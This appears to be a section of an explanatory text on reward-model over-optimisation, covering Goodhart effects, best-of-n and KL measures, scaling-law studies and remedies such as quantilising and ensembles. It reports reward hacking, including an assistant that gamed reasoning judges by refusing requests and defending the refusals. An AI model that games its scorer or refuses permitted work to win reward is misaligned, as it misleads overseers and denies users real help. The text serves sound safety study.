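A preference model can be right about nearly every plan and still mislead a planner that considers enough of them. If the model badly overrates one plan in 1,000, a planner that compares three plans has about a 0.3% chance of seeing an overrated one. If the planner compares 10,000, it will see about ten and probably choose one of them, because it picks the plan with the highest score.

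Charlie Steiner raised this problem in a comment on Gao's 2021 essay, where he asked whether a language model is safe enough to consult during a search for good actions. He compared the danger to DeepDream, a Google program that alters an image to strengthen an image classifier's response. If the program optimises for "dog" long enough, the picture fills up with eyes and snouts. The classifier then gives "dog" a very high score, though nobody would mistake the picture for one. A kitchen plan optimised in the same way might be full of considerate phrases but do nothing sensible with the jigsaw.

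The classifier does well on ordinary photographs, so testing it on them wouldn't reveal the problem. Most of the tests in earlier sections have the same limitation, because they measure how often a model agrees with people about ordinary examples. Researchers call it over-optimisation when a planner searches so hard that the score keeps rising while the thing it was meant to measure falls.

### How much of a high score is real

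Suppose a plan's score is its true value V plus an error E, and that V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Among plans with score s, the average true value is

s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = s/2

So a plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The score overstates the plan's value, but a higher score still means a better plan, so searching harder still helps.

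This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. In the last column below, E follows a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, and V stays the same.

| Score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
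| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

About one plan in 1,000 has an error above 10, while practically none has a true value above 10. A very high score therefore nearly always comes from a large error. These errors also have a larger variance, 3, but if they were normal with that variance, a plan that scores 100 would still be worth 25.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the errors are independent of the true values and heavy-tailed enough compared with them, the average true value of plans that score above a threshold falls back to the average of all plans as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

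### Measuring how hard a planner has searched

The simplest kind of search is best-of-n, in which a planner samples n plans from a starting model and picks the one with the highest score. Researchers usually measure the strength of a search by the KL divergence between the planner's choices and the starting model's. For best-of-n there is an exact formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the KL divergence by ranking all possible plans by score from 0 to 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a plan at rank u by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the plans picked, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

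For n = 16 the distance is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. For n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.91. With the normal errors above, the best of 16 plans is worth about 1.2 on average and the best of 1,000 about 2.3.

A small KL divergence from the starting model doesn't guarantee safety if errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a planner could behave like the starting model 99% of the time and otherwise pick a plan that scores over 1,000. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, its average score would rise by more than 10, while its true value would hardly change. Its KL divergence would be only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two plans. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, a planner can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

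They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, harder optimisation keeps finding better plans. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a model scores very good and very bad plans exactly, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on plans whose true value is between −1 and 1. Almost all of the highest scores then go to these mediocre plans, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value.

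*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than choosing at random if the errors are largest for the worst plans. When n is 64, nearly half of the picks come from the top 1% of scores, so a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do. In real tests, though, the researchers seldom found harm. When choosing among up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, none of four reward models showed a clear decline if it could see both question and answer. In a wider test with 32 responses per prompt, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. These were fairly mild searches on tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show what a much harder search for a pleasing plan would do.

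### The first careful measurements

A year after his essay, Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI measured over-optimisation directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these. They then optimised a language model's answers against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

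The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted it well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the improvement in gold score, and α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and loses all its gains by d = 5. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning peaks at about d = 4.5 and loses all its gains by about d = 12. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

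One of their examples asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, according to a small reward model, was a sponge. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado. The small model's score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score had fallen from 0.48 to −0.34. (With 30,000 samples the winner was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge, so the gold model isn't a perfect judge either.)

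Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. They attribute part of the shortfall at lower distances to ordinary noise. They also note that the experiment leaves out any gap between people's labels and what people want, the gap Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO.

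### Current reward models and judges

Over-optimisation still affects newer models. In one experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 responses. Of the three, the standard model gave its own picks the highest scores, but the gold model gave those picks the lowest.

Many developers now use language models as judges, which write out a verdict instead of computing a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion weights to imitate a much larger gold judge, then trained assistants to score highly with these smaller judges. When the judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, the assistants ended up with nearly perfect scores from their own judge and poor scores from the gold one.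 With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and declined later, but none of them prevented the decline.

Judges that had learned to reason like the gold judge seemed to solve the problem, because the gold score kept rising. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one of the assistants had learned to earn high scores by refusing requests and arguing that refusal was correct. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where the assistant, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, scored about 90% on creative writing and beat several far more capable models. In any experiment that uses a model in place of people, a rising gold score may only mean that the assistant has learned to exploit the gold model's mistakes too.

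*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied models that judge short stories. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than judges that didn't, but the judges that didn't reason trained better writers in seven of eight comparisons. In another test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. The gold model also answered without reasoning, which may have favoured judges of the same kind. When a different model compared the best stories from two settings, it preferred those from writers trained with the non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases, so these judges' advantage may not reflect real quality.

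They also found that larger judges usually trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. But a stronger writer may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. With the same reasoning judge, a writer with 8 billion weights peaked around step 130, while one with 4 billion peaked around step 320. Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they compared two model sizes, but they measured KL divergence instead of training steps.

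These experiments suggest that larger preference models resist over-optimisation better. They don't show whether better pretraining is the reason, because a larger model may also learn more from the preference labels. In a related comparison by Raychev and colleagues, training a reasoning judge on preference labels raised its writer's peak rating to 803. By step 460, however, the rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 that a writer trained with the original judge, which had no such labels, had reached by then.

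Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the gain from search depends on the amount of preference data. They added a scoring layer to Qwen3 base models and trained them on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Further search therefore stops helping once K exceeds about log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain, which is proportional to √log M, by only about 40%.

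Their theory assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about which responses are good. A network that had learned from text what people want could in principle do better than this limit. But they fitted only the growth with more data, so their results don't show how much of a head start pretraining gave.

### Remedies that limit the search

The most common remedy is the KL penalty from preference training, which here keeps the planner close to plans that people might write. The penalty relies on a good model of how people act, learned in pretraining, but it can help even if the model of what people want is poor. It won't remove bad plans that are common, such as sweeping everything into a box.

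Keeping the planner close to its starting policy also limits how much good it can do. If true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain can't exceed σ√(2K), where K is the planner's KL divergence from that policy. For a planner that diverges as much as best-of-16 sampling does, the limit is about 1.9 standard deviations, even if the planner knows the owner's wishes perfectly. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent the decline, and Raychev and colleagues got their best results with the weakest penalty they tried.

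Jessica Taylor proposed another remedy, quantilising, in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The planner starts from a trusted distribution of plans, ranks the plans by score, and chooses at random from the top fraction q. Each plan in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so no kind of plan can become more than 1/q times as likely, however wrong the scores are.

Suppose one human-like plan in 10,000 is a disaster. The table compares two choices of q. The average is calculated using the normally distributed values and errors from earlier.

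| Planner chooses from | Average true value | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 1 in 100 |

A planner that always took the highest-scoring plan could choose a disaster every time. Choosing the best of 100 sampled plans, like choosing at random from the top 1%, makes no plan more than 100 times as likely. This limit applies only when the planner chooses whole plans. If it chose each of ten steps separately from the top 10%, a disastrous sequence could become up to 10 billion times as likely.

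*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from. A pretrained language model is an obvious candidate, but it would also produce the plans of vandals and careless people, and someone would need to know roughly how often its plans end in disaster. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, is sceptical that weaker optimisation in general would be worth the loss of performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, good and bad.

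### Remedies that improve or check the scores

A planner can also score each plan with several preference models and mark down plans whose scores differ. Suppose three models score the tray plan 7, 7 and 6, and a strange plan 10, 10 and 2. The strange plan has the higher average, 7.3 against 6.7, but a planner that compares lowest scores chooses the tray plan. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes both rules and a third, which lowers a plan's average score according to how much the models' scores differ.

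This takes more computing and rules out good plans that only some of the models score highly. It fails when the models share an error. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit leanings from the network they are built on, so several models built on the same network are likely to share some. If they had all learned "what sounds polite" in pretraining instead of "what the owner wants", they would all give the wrong plan a high score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids training several models by adding pessimism to the search with a single one.

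The planner could also use the same disagreement to decide when to defer to people, asking the owner about the strange plan instead of rejecting it. It would rarely need to ask if its preference model were accurate. With a poor model, asking could still prevent mistakes, but a hard search tends to find plans that the model scores highly and with high confidence, and the planner never asks the owner about those.

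People can instead approve every step. The Google DeepMind report describes training in which an agent gets feedback on whether each action seems wise and doesn't learn from later outcomes. An agent trained this way has no incentive to set up a trick that succeeds ten steps later. But this training takes a lot of human attention, and the agent may not learn good plans whose early steps look pointless to the person approving them.

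Finally, developers can keep collecting judgements on the plans a system now produces, and retrain the preference model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same each time. If reinforcement learning covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is higher than with a single round by β × d × ln k. In the earlier example, where one round reached a peak of about 1.8, two rounds would add 1.2 and four would add 2.4. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

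Retraining can start from an inaccurate model, though a better one would need fewer corrections. But it only works if the judges recognise the model's mistakes. If they had been fooled like the gold judge in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, each new round of labels would have rewarded the trick again.
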